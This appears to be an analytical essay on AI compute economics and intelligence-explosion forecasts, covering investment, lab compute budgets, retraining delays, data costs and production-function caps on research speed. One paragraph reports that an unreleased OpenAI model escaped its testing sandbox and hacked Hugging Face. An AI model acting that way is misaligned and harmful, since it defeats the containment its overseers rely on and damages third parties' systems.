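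With these assumptions, the best policy in *GATE* is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho call dubious in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Instead of perfect foresight, users can assume that investors learn what compute can automate only as it happens. They can also assume that investors ignore research benefits that go to others. Either change lowers investment, and uncertainty also slows automation. Whether money runs short before automation therefore depends mostly on how much the user thinks investors know.

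### Assumed spending and actual spending

Two scenario forecasts are easier to check. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would use around 10 gigawatts by December 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from its historical rate of 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031.

| Forecast | Assumed path | Position in late 2026 |
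|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World chip spending doubles about every 3 years | Far too slow: the four biggest cloud companies planned about 80 per cent more capital spending in 2026 alone |
| Epoch AI, on lead times | OpenAI's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, then more slowly | Too slow so far: OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in 2025 and was expected to grow at least 2.5-fold in 2026 |
| METR | 2.6-fold a year until 2029 | About right for OpenAI |
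| AI 2027 | About 10 gigawatts by December 2027 | Within reach: OpenAI and Anthropic were each expected to pass 5 gigawatts in 2026 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's forecast, slowing from about 2028 | Too early to tell |
| Europe 2031 | 1.25-fold a year by 2031 | Too early to tell |

Davidson's spending path is the most clearly outdated. The AI Futures Project found that with newer data on compute and algorithms, his model predicts AI that can do all cognitive tasks in the late 2020s or early 2030s, rather than around 2040. The project's own compute path may also be too low. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had not revised the path since December 2025, though one of the three forecasters now expected more capital spending.

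Europe 2031 attributes its slowdown mainly to a shortage of ASML's chip-printing machines, so the limit would be chip supply rather than money. Whitfill and colleagues are unusual in starting from a company's spending plan, in this case OpenAI's, though OpenAI may have considered chip supply when making it.

Their projected compute path is still untested, but progress is already ahead of their dates. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of any public model is 27 hours. At that pace, models would reach a one-month horizon (about 166 working hours) in the second half of 2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown.

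The faster doubling is also evidence against the rule that progress is proportional to compute growth. The rate of horizon growth nearly doubled, so under the rule compute growth should have risen from about threefold a year to about eightfold. OpenAI's data-centre power has probably grown no faster than before. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but the improvement is far too small to raise compute growth to eightfold. AI's contribution to research may explain part of the extra progress, and new training methods may explain the rest.

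Forecasts of automation have also moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a laboratory would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the later update, the forecaster who had become more optimistic about spending gave a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. So coding will probably be automated before compute growth slows much. Fully automating research also requires AI that can choose which experiments to run, and could easily come after the slowdown.

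### Would investors pay more as automation approaches?

Forecasts that set the path of compute in advance can be criticized for leaving out how investors would respond to progress. If AI research looked a year from automation, the company about to achieve it might be worth far more than today's laboratories, and investors should be eager to fund it. Davidson built this response into his model. Rising revenue could also increase spending on compute, even if investors doubted that automation was close. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that the leading AI company's annualized revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and that the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project uses this relationship to help estimate when automation will happen, but in its model the extra revenue does not lead to extra compute.

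Investors' behaviour in autumn 2026 only partly supports the objection. Coding was closer to automation than ever, yet investors hesitated to buy OpenAI's shares while buying Anthropic's above the proposed price. Both companies had leading models, so investors seem to have valued revenue more than the prospect of automated research. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute growth can continue until 2030, but gives investor sentiment as an example of what could most credibly interrupt it.

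Even if investors become convinced, they have to wait for new chips, and larger orders take longer. Epoch AI's Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the wait. A data centre costing $10–30 billion takes two to three years to build. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. Because returns are uncertain, Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand in steps and check the results of each before paying for the next, so longer waits also delay the next decision. They estimate that these delays would push OpenAI's first trillion dollars' worth of compute from about 2030 to about 2035.

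Investors who become convinced a year before automation would therefore be too late to finance most new data centres, and much too late for new factories. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so investors could still pay for a laboratory to take over existing chips, although such a shift can happen only once.

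The lag is a strong reply only if the explosion takes months rather than years. The forecaster who raised his expectations for capital spending also thinks that explosions of five years or more would be quite unlikely if the model included faster chip production. Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times could shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Better measures of AI's economic value could also persuade investors to commit money before they see sales.

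Signed contracts do not guarantee that fast growth will continue. The roughly $105 billion a year that Anthropic has agreed to pay until 2030 would not cover a fleet that triples every year. For the fleet to still be tripling in 2029, investors and lenders would have to commit much more money in 2027, perhaps before they know how close research is to being automated.

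## How a laboratory divides its compute

Final training runs would use only a small part of the chips that investors pay for. Most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments and to serving customers, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips would still have enough compute to train new models. The experiments would largely determine how much better those models were than earlier ones.

### OpenAI's budget in 2024

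The most detailed public estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to those documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on training compute and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the cost of that research over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D). On these figures, R&D took 74 per cent of the compute budget and serving customers took 26 per cent.

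Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. Models come out some months after training, so it counted those that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly rent per chip ($1.50 to $3). Values near the middle of those ranges give roughly $400 million. For the other models, such as GPT-4o, it estimated the number of calculations and priced them at standard rates. Some of these estimates are very loose; for the video model Sora Turbo, the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. The estimated total for all the final runs was about $500 million, or 10 per cent of spending on R&D compute and 7 per cent of spending on all compute.

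The exact share of R&D compute spent on final training runs is uncertain, but plausible changes to the assumptions don't make it large. With all three inputs for GPT-4.5 at the top of their ranges, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, still under a quarter of R&D compute spending. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years rather than two, the share for all final runs falls to 8 per cent. The spending figures date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter. They also seem to leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

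The other $4.5 billion paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking about 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, as jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them.

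A new generation of models does not always need a larger final run. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected final-run compute to rise again with GPT-6. But a run as expensive as GPT-4.5's would take less than 1 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, by Epoch AI's count.

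### The division in 2026

In his August 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said that laboratories had so far put about 50 per cent of their compute into research (experiments), 10 per cent into development (training the models themselves) and 40 per cent into serving customers. He gave no separate figure for the compute used by AI agents that do research inside the laboratory, but it presumably counts as research.

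According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI used reporting by The Information to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which puts the customer share at about 40 per cent of the two combined.

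| | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | less than a third |
| Dylan Patel's general figure, August 2026 | 60% | 40% |

Anthropic was able to reduce the share of its compute that served customers while its sales rose sharply, because each chip serving them earned far more. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $1.70 of revenue in 2025 and more than $5 in the first half of 2026. Laboratories could move still more chips from customers to research, but they would lose the revenue those chips earn.

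### One training run and the whole fleet

Dylan Patel said that Anthropic pretrained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Taking 200 megawatts as the figure, the run used

200 megawatts × 2/12 of a year ≈ 33 megawatt-years

A 2-gigawatt fleet, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic each had in January 2026, provides 2,000 megawatt-years of computing a year, and the run uses 1.7 per cent of that. At the usual rent of $10–15 million per megawatt per year, the run costs $330–500 million, about as much as GPT-4.5.

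The whole fleet could repeat the run 60 times a year if it did nothing else. The tenth that Dylan Patel attributes to development could repeat it six times a year, one run after another. A laboratory that lost its funding for new chips but could still pay its rent would have ample compute for its next pretraining run.

However, repeating a run with the same methods and data produces much the same model. To train a better one on the same chips, the laboratory needs better methods or data, and most of its R&D compute goes into finding them. In Dylan Patel's breakdown, research uses five times as much compute as development. If each run's total includes its share of that research, the compute per run rises from 33 megawatt-years to 200, or 10 per cent of the fleet's annual capacity.

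The 33 megawatt-years also omit reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them. Dylan Patel thought this stage used fewer chips at any one time than pretraining. His interviewer suggested that it probably used more compute in total, and they did not settle the point. If reinforcement learning took twice as much compute as pretraining, the two stages together would need 100 megawatt-years, or 5 per cent of the fleet's capacity for the year, not counting failed runs.

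Chinese laboratories suggest that a company can stay close to the leaders without much compute for experiments. Dylan Patel put the entire fleets of most leading Chinese laboratories at 100–200 megawatts, about the size of the cluster that pretrained Mythos, but he did not think their models were far behind. One reason, Denain and Wu suggest, is that a company behind the leaders can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models, and so skip many experiments. MiniMax's larger share of compute for final runs fits this explanation, though Z.ai's share does not. But a leading laboratory in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have nobody to copy, so it would have to run the experiments itself.

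### Would retraining slow an explosion?

Time could limit final training runs more than chips do. If Anthropic could have spread the Mythos run evenly over 2 gigawatts of chips, pretraining would have taken about six days instead of two months. Dylan Patel said that laboratories can't do this because coordinating so many chips is hard, especially across several sites. Many discoveries about training improve the AI systems doing the research only after the laboratory has used those discoveries to train a new model, so long runs could slow an explosion even with plenty of chips.

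Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, approaches the problem in two ways, beginning with a short calculation. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

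With retraining, a laboratory produces each generation of AI by finding better software and then training a new model with it. To double the pace of this cycle, it has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of efficiency halve the time needed to find better software. The laboratory halves the training time by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, rather than a smarter model with the same compute. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

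The faster progress would otherwise accelerate, the larger the penalty from retraining. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. At Davidson and Houlden's later central estimate for the returns to research, an r of 1.2, the pace doubles only after about 20 doublings of efficiency, so the extra doubling for retraining raises the requirement by about 5 per cent.

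Forethought assumes that research and training happen one after the other, which exaggerates the delay from retraining, since researchers can keep working while a model trains. It also assumes that a training run needing half the compute can finish in half the time. If laboratories can't split the work among chips well enough for that, retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more.

The second approach is a spreadsheet simulation. It assumes that a laboratory has just spent 100 days training an AI that can do all the laboratory's research, and now uses the same chips to improve that AI. In one version, all the chips work on better algorithms, which take effect immediately. In the other, half the chips work on algorithms and half continue the training, so better algorithms improve the AI only gradually. Both versions run until the equations give infinite capability. Real progress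 would reach some limit earlier, but the comparison still shows how much training delays progress. Forethought also tried a 30-day initial training run.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Length without retraining | With retraining, 30-day initial run | With retraining, 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
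| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the last row, software also starts out improving more than twice as fast as in the others.

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with a delay of 20 per cent in the short calculation. The results differ because in the short calculation laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. The spreadsheet starts with software improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025, while training still takes as long as before, so its result applies best if automation arrives suddenly. Laboratories are automating research in stages, beginning with coding, which favours the smaller delay. But pretraining Mythos still took about two months, which falls between the table's two cases.

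The spreadsheet may also give retraining too much compute. It assigns half the chips to training, whereas development takes only a sixth of R&D compute in Dylan Patel's breakdown. Patel expects training's share to rise as AI takes over research, which would narrow the gap. Some improvements need no retraining, including better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient ways to run a finished model. But new training in the spreadsheet always adds to earlier training, whereas a new architecture might force a laboratory to discard its existing model and start again, which would take longer.

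Forethought concludes that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating, but that an explosion would probably last at least ten months. It could be shorter if training runs already took a month or less, or if improvements that need no retraining were large.

Retraining on existing chips requires no money for new ones, but the time it takes makes a shortage of money more harmful. If a fleet that would have tripled each year stopped growing when the explosion began, it would be too small by a factor of 1.6 after five months and 4.3 after 16 months. In the middle row of the table, a 100-day training run therefore turns a modest shortage of chips into a serious one.

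### Paying for data

Laboratories also pay people to produce training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives several examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has moved from crowd workers towards experts with formal credentials. Startups such as Mechanize turn real software into training environments, simulated settings where an AI practises tasks and receives a score. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these environments to a video game that the AI can play billions of times.

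A thousand experts creating training data full time at an assumed $150 an hour would cost about $300 million a year, a little less than the estimated cost of pretraining Mythos. Laboratories could need more of this data before AI research is automated. Forethought thinks that if models continue to transfer skills poorly between tasks, laboratories may have to create data for most parts of a researcher's job. They might record researchers' screens or build large numbers of training environments. A laboratory can hire experts much faster than it can build a data centre, so extra money could speed up this work within months. Limited funding could therefore restrict how much data a laboratory can create, even when no more chips are available.

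Forethought does not expect the intelligence explosion to need ever more data once AI can do the research. Better software achieves the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments. Improving the quality of data will be harder, because current methods mostly draw on what human experts already know or have built. To go beyond the best humans, AI will have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer.

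AI systems that do research may also struggle to use their own discoveries. Today's models can work with the main ideas of machine learning because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. Nothing like that would exist for a technique an AI had just invented. Since AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something new, it might at first be worse at working with the new technique than with the old one.

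Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It argues that they slow every stage by about the same proportion, so even if every step takes 50 per cent longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. But if better data became harder to make with each generation, the returns to research, r, would fall. If r started at 1.2, a fall of a sixth, to 1, would be enough to end the acceleration.

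Automation would remove much of what a laboratory pays people to produce data, but AI systems that write examples and build environments need chips, which the laboratory would have to take from experiments or customers. During an explosion, a laboratory would therefore produce data mainly with compute it already has. It would need more money for data again when it wanted to automate other kinds of work. Forethought estimates that recording 1,000 people in one occupation for four months would give an AI about 300 years of experience. Companies with valuable private data might charge a very high price for it, perhaps in shares of the AI company.

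## Moving chips from customers to research

A laboratory that cannot pay for new chips can still give its researchers more compute by serving fewer customers. The chips are already running, so this is far faster than building a new data centre. But the laboratory loses the revenue from the customers it stops serving.

### How much compute research would gain

In Dylan Patel's breakdown, research and training take 60 per cent of a laboratory's compute and customers take the other 40. If the laboratory stopped serving customers altogether, it would have 100/60, or 1.67, times as much compute for research. A fleet that triples every year grows by that much in

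12 × ln(1.67) / ln(3) ≈ 5.6 months

The laboratory can make this gain only once, because afterward it has no customers' chips left to move.

The gain is smaller if customers use less of the fleet to begin with, or if some chips cannot be switched to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative split in which 64 per cent of compute goes to research to make AI more capable, 19 per cent goes to serving customers, and 7 per cent sits idle. Most of the rest goes to misuse filters and other research.

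| Starting division | Research share before | Research share after | Gain | Equivalent growth of a tripling fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel's general figure | 60% | 100% | 1.67 times | 5.6 months |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, if customers took a third | 67% | 100% | 1.5 times | 4.4 months |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 100% | 1.35 times | 3.3 months |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 64% | 83% | 1.3 times | 2.8 months |

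Even the largest of these gains would only partly make up for a year or two of lost growth. Suppose a laboratory stops adding chips and moves all its customers' chips to research. After one year, its research compute would be 1.8 times smaller than if it had kept its customers and kept tripling its fleet each year. Without the move, it would be three times smaller. After two years, the gap would be 5.4 times with the move and nine times without it. However, a well-funded rival could also move its customers' chips to research, and its lead would then be three times after one year and nine times after two.

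The effect on the speed of research is smaller still. With the middle values in Davidson and Houlden's equations, 1.67 times as much compute would speed up software progress by about 16 per cent if it were used only for more experiments, and by about 36 per cent if it were also used to run more AI researchers.

Laboratories have much more room to cut research's share of their chips than to raise it. In Dean and Larsen's second example, a laboratory that is deliberately slowing down uses 20 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 51 per cent for customers. Cutting the research share from 64 per cent to 20 would undo nearly thirteen months of growth in research compute.

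### Did laboratories move chips in 2026?

In his August interview, Dylan Patel said the labs had been moving compute from customers to research for about three months. He inferred this from Anthropic, which was adding more compute each month than the month before, although its annualized revenue was no longer rising by $25 billion a month. He called it "self-evident" that more of each new megawatt must be going to research.

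It is less evident than that, because revenue depends on three things:

revenue = fleet size × share serving customers × revenue per megawatt serving customers

Slower revenue growth is evidence of a smaller customer share of chips only if revenue per megawatt holds steady, and in 2026 it did not. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. If its fleet grew evenly from 2 gigawatts to 5 over the year, average capacity rose by only about 30 per cent between those quarters, so revenue per megawatt of the whole fleet nearly doubled. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows a similar rise in the company's accounts, from about $0.69 of revenue per dollar of compute cost in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue per megawatt could hardly keep doubling every quarter, and once that growth slowed, revenue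 growth would have slowed too, even if no chips changed use.

There were also ordinary reasons for sales to slow. Mowshowitz says customers disliked Anthropic's recent Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was an impressive rival, and there was perhaps a seasonal dip. Laboratories were also holding back their best models, which Dylan Patel himself says limits revenue per megawatt. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter, nearly twice as fast as its fleet, again assuming even growth.

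Anthropic's spending is better evidence. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute costs in the first half of 2026, compared with about 40 per cent in 2025. This supports Dylan Patel's claim about the direction of the shift, though most of those six months came before the period he was describing. The 2025 figure comes from press reports rather than the company's filing, so the two figures may divide costs differently.

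Chips that a laboratory frees from one use will not necessarily go to making AI more capable. In 2026, OpenAI moved compute within research, not from customers to research. One of its unreleased models had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then delayed a major reinforcement-learning run, according to *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Sources' interview with OpenAI's chief executive. 许's *Altman谈下一代模型*, a Chinese-language account of the interview, adds that the company moved a large amount of compute to alignment and safety monitoring.

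### The price in lost revenue

Dwarkesh Patel worked out what moving chips from customers to research might cost a laboratory at the end of 2027. In his example, the laboratory has 20 gigawatts and can earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt that serves customers. Raising the share for research and training from 60 to 70 per cent would take 2 gigawatts from customers, which would give the laboratory a sixth more compute for research and training but cost it $200 billion a year in revenue. Moving all 8 gigawatts that originally served customers would cost $800 billion a year.

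At 2026 prices, a laboratory with money would rent more chips before it turned customers away. Ten per cent of a 5-gigawatt fleet is 500 megawatts, which would earn $25 billion a year at Anthropic's best rate of $50 million per megawatt. Renting another 500 megawatts would cost $5–7.5 billion a year on ordinary terms, or $12.5–20 billion at the prices SpaceX charged for finished chips. Moving chips from customers to research makes sense mainly when there are none available to rent. It can also appeal to a laboratory that cannot afford the rent, but the lost revenue would leave it even shorter of money.

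The first chips moved would cost less than the average, since a laboratory could begin with the customers who pay least, including people who use ChatGPT for free. It could also stop before it needed outside money. To cover the rent on the whole fleet, it has to keep this share of its chips serving customers:

share needed = rent per megawatt / revenue per megawatt serving customers

If rent is $12 million per megawatt and each megawatt serving customers earns $50 million, Anthropic can cover its rent with 24 per cent of its fleet serving customers. It could then raise research from 60 to 76 per cent of the fleet, a gain equal to about two and a half months of growth. At the $27 million per megawatt estimated earlier for OpenAI, the share needed to cover rent is 44 per cent, more than the 40 per cent that serves customers in Dylan Patel's breakdown. OpenAI could not move any chips to research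 without asking investors to pay more of its rent.

Both figures leave out salaries and other costs. For Anthropic, these came to about $5 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as it spent on compute, although some of that was pay in shares. The company therefore had less room to move chips from customers to research than the figures imply.

Dylan Patel expects laboratories to move chips to research anyway as revenue per megawatt rises. If it doubles, a laboratory can earn the same total from half as many chips. Keeping 40 per cent of its chips for customers would then produce large profits for shareholders, but he thinks executives and boards would rather build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do. In his view, the only reason to serve so many customers is to pay for a larger training fleet. Higher revenue per megawatt also means that a laboratory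 gives up more revenue for each chip it moves, as Dwarkesh Patel's example shows, but it may accept that if its total revenue isn't falling.

A laboratory could also keep its customers but reserve its best model for its own researchers. Dylan Patel thought that in an intelligence explosion Anthropic might use a model internally six months before selling anything as good. Whether customers would keep paying is uncertain. In 许's account, Altman said that OpenAI's existing models could support its products and revenue without a new release. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing soon afterward, which suggests that older models might hold sales steady for a while but would not pay for a growing fleet of chips.

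### How long could savings pay the rent?

A laboratory with enough cash could stop serving all its customers for a time. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, and then raised about $118 billion from new shares, for a total of about $240 billion. This excludes its unused credit line, which lenders might not honour for a company with no sales.

A 5-gigawatt fleet costs $50–75 billion a year at ordinary rents, so $240 billion would last three to five years. If other costs stayed at their second-quarter rate of about $20 billion a year and were all paid in cash, the money would last two and a half to three and a half years.

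Anthropic's signed commitments shorten that. It owes $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026 and about $378 billion more by the end of 2030. If it paid the $378 billion in equal yearly amounts, its $240 billion would run out after about two and a half years, or about two counting other costs. It would also get new chips for those payments, so its fleet would keep growing for much of that time. Anthropic could therefore serve no customers during a one-year explosion and still pay its bills, though it would need customers or investors again soon afterward.

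OpenAI is in a much weaker position. As a private company, it does not publish its cash balance, but each $10 billion would pay the rent on 5 gigawatts for only seven to ten weeks. The roughly $11 billion it had secured by early December would last eight to eleven weeks. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, and would burn about twice as much without its customers' payments.

### What would hold a laboratory back

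Customer contracts are probably a weak obstacle to moving chips to research. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", because most customers pay for what they use. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that when compute is short, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity. Limiting usage and delaying new customers would also free chips for research without ending service.

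But customers who are free to use less can also switch to a rival. If they rebuild their software around the rival's model, they may not come back after the intelligence explosion, and in the meantime their payments help the rival rent chips. Anthropic may also be unable to move some of the chips to research. Dylan Patel's count of Anthropic's compute includes the chips Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models to Amazon's own cloud customers.

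The hardware limits what the freed chips can do. A large pretraining run needs fast connections between many thousands of chips, because they constantly exchange results. A finished model can run on a much smaller group of chips, and a laboratory may have many such groups at scattered sites that it could not easily combine for one large run. It could use them instead for smaller experiments, for AI agents that do research, or for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task much as it would produce answers for customers. Dylan Patel expects most compute eventually to go to generating such attempts for training, though he warned that more attempts do not necessarily improve a model.

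A lab that moves leased chips from customers to research loses the revenue from them but still owes the rent. According to Tully, Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent, by value, of the compute contracts listed in its October filing. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion and warns that they are fixed while its revenue can change. Anthropic could save money by ending its SpaceX lease, which needs only ninety days' notice, but it would lose much of the compute it had freed for research by turning customers away.

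Investors might object to a company giving up hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, but Anthropic's investors would find it hard to prevent. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, a company organized by its founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The company is also legally required to balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. Investors had some warning too, since Mowshowitz reads the filing's business plan as having at its core recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. They could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later.

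Altman has argued that such pressure is a reason for OpenAI to stay private. In June 2026 he told staff that the faster recursive self-improvement seemed likely to arrive, the more OpenAI might gain by delaying its share listing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* quotes him saying that "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time". In the interview that 许 describes, he said that a listed company that paused training, and lost short-term revenue as a result, would face heavy pressure from its share price.

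Altman repeated the point to Fortune in September, saying that, given the safety concerns, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said he would stand up to investors if he had to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He was talking about slowing research for safety, whereas moving customers' chips to research would speed it up. But both would reduce revenue in the short term, so shareholders might resist either.

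Altman also had more practical reasons to delay going public. The Decoder points out that OpenAI was still burning cash and that Anthropic's growth looked stronger. OpenAI still depends on investors while it stays private, as its troubled autumn funding round showed. Anthropic's public share sale alone raised enough to rent 5 gigawatts of computing capacity for 15 to 22 months.

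## How fast research can go on a fixed stock of chips

A laboratory that moves all the chips serving its customers to research gains at most about two-thirds more research compute, and it can do this only once. If no new chips arrive, any further speedup has to come from research labour, which AI could multiply by hundreds or thousands. The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that these AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips to run experiments, because people who train AI models often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it.

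### The cap on research speed

Both sides of the dispute use a production function, an economist's formula for how much a given mix of inputs produces:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Each is a multiple of today's level, so each starts at 1. The weight α measures how much compute matters: at the start, 1 per cent more compute speeds up progress by about α per cent. The remaining number, ρ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution:

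σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative (σ below 1), L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

fastest possible pace = α^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the cap is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times today's pace. With ρ at −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no cap.

The table shows how research would approach each cap when α is 0.5. Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation corresponds to 900 times today's labour.

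| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 900 times | With 1 million times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, most of the rows show similar speed-ups. A laboratory could therefore get a large speed-up from its first AI researchers and still not know whether the speed-up would eventually be capped at 6 or have no cap.

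The caps also depend heavily on α, which nobody has measured well. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, α equals compute's share of research spending. By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of developing frontier models, which would make α about two-thirds. That would lower the cap from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

### Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's replies

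Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research and borrowed one from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in American factories was 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that at this value an explosion would end after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency.

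Tom Davidson, replying in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap research at 2 to 100 times today's pace. He gives seven reasons AI research could go faster than these estimates suggest.

He first points out that ρ is hard to measure because other influences on output are hard to separate out. This is a reason to trust the factory estimates less, but the true value could be higher or lower. The same applies to his point that the estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more.

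Davidson also argues that estimates over longer periods give a higher ρ, close to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have most of. Factories take years or decades to do this, but fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. This is plausible for planning and writing code, but less so for methods that need testing, because the tests would use the same scarce chips. Davidson points out that in principle AI systems could reason through the arithmetic of an experiment instead of running it, so labour could replace compute entirely. He agrees that this isn't feasible in practice. It also wouldn't save chips, because AI systems need them to think.

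Factory data cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, better researchers alone could produce a speed-up about as large as the cap at ρ = −0.4. The estimate is uncertain because only eight people were surveyed and none had seen such a laboratory.

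He next argues that the low caps are implausible in themselves. He thinks that even on today's chips, unlimited brilliant researchers could improve every part of the training process, design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and a cap below 30 somewhat implausible, which leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. These estimates rest on informed judgment rather than measurement, and he says a sceptic could simply accept a low cap.

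The reply he considers most important is that AI research has many routes to improvement. The formula treats compute as necessary for every route, but labs could choose the routes that need it least, such as better software around a finished model or better training data. This would raise the cap, but perhaps not for long, because the routes that need little compute may run out first.

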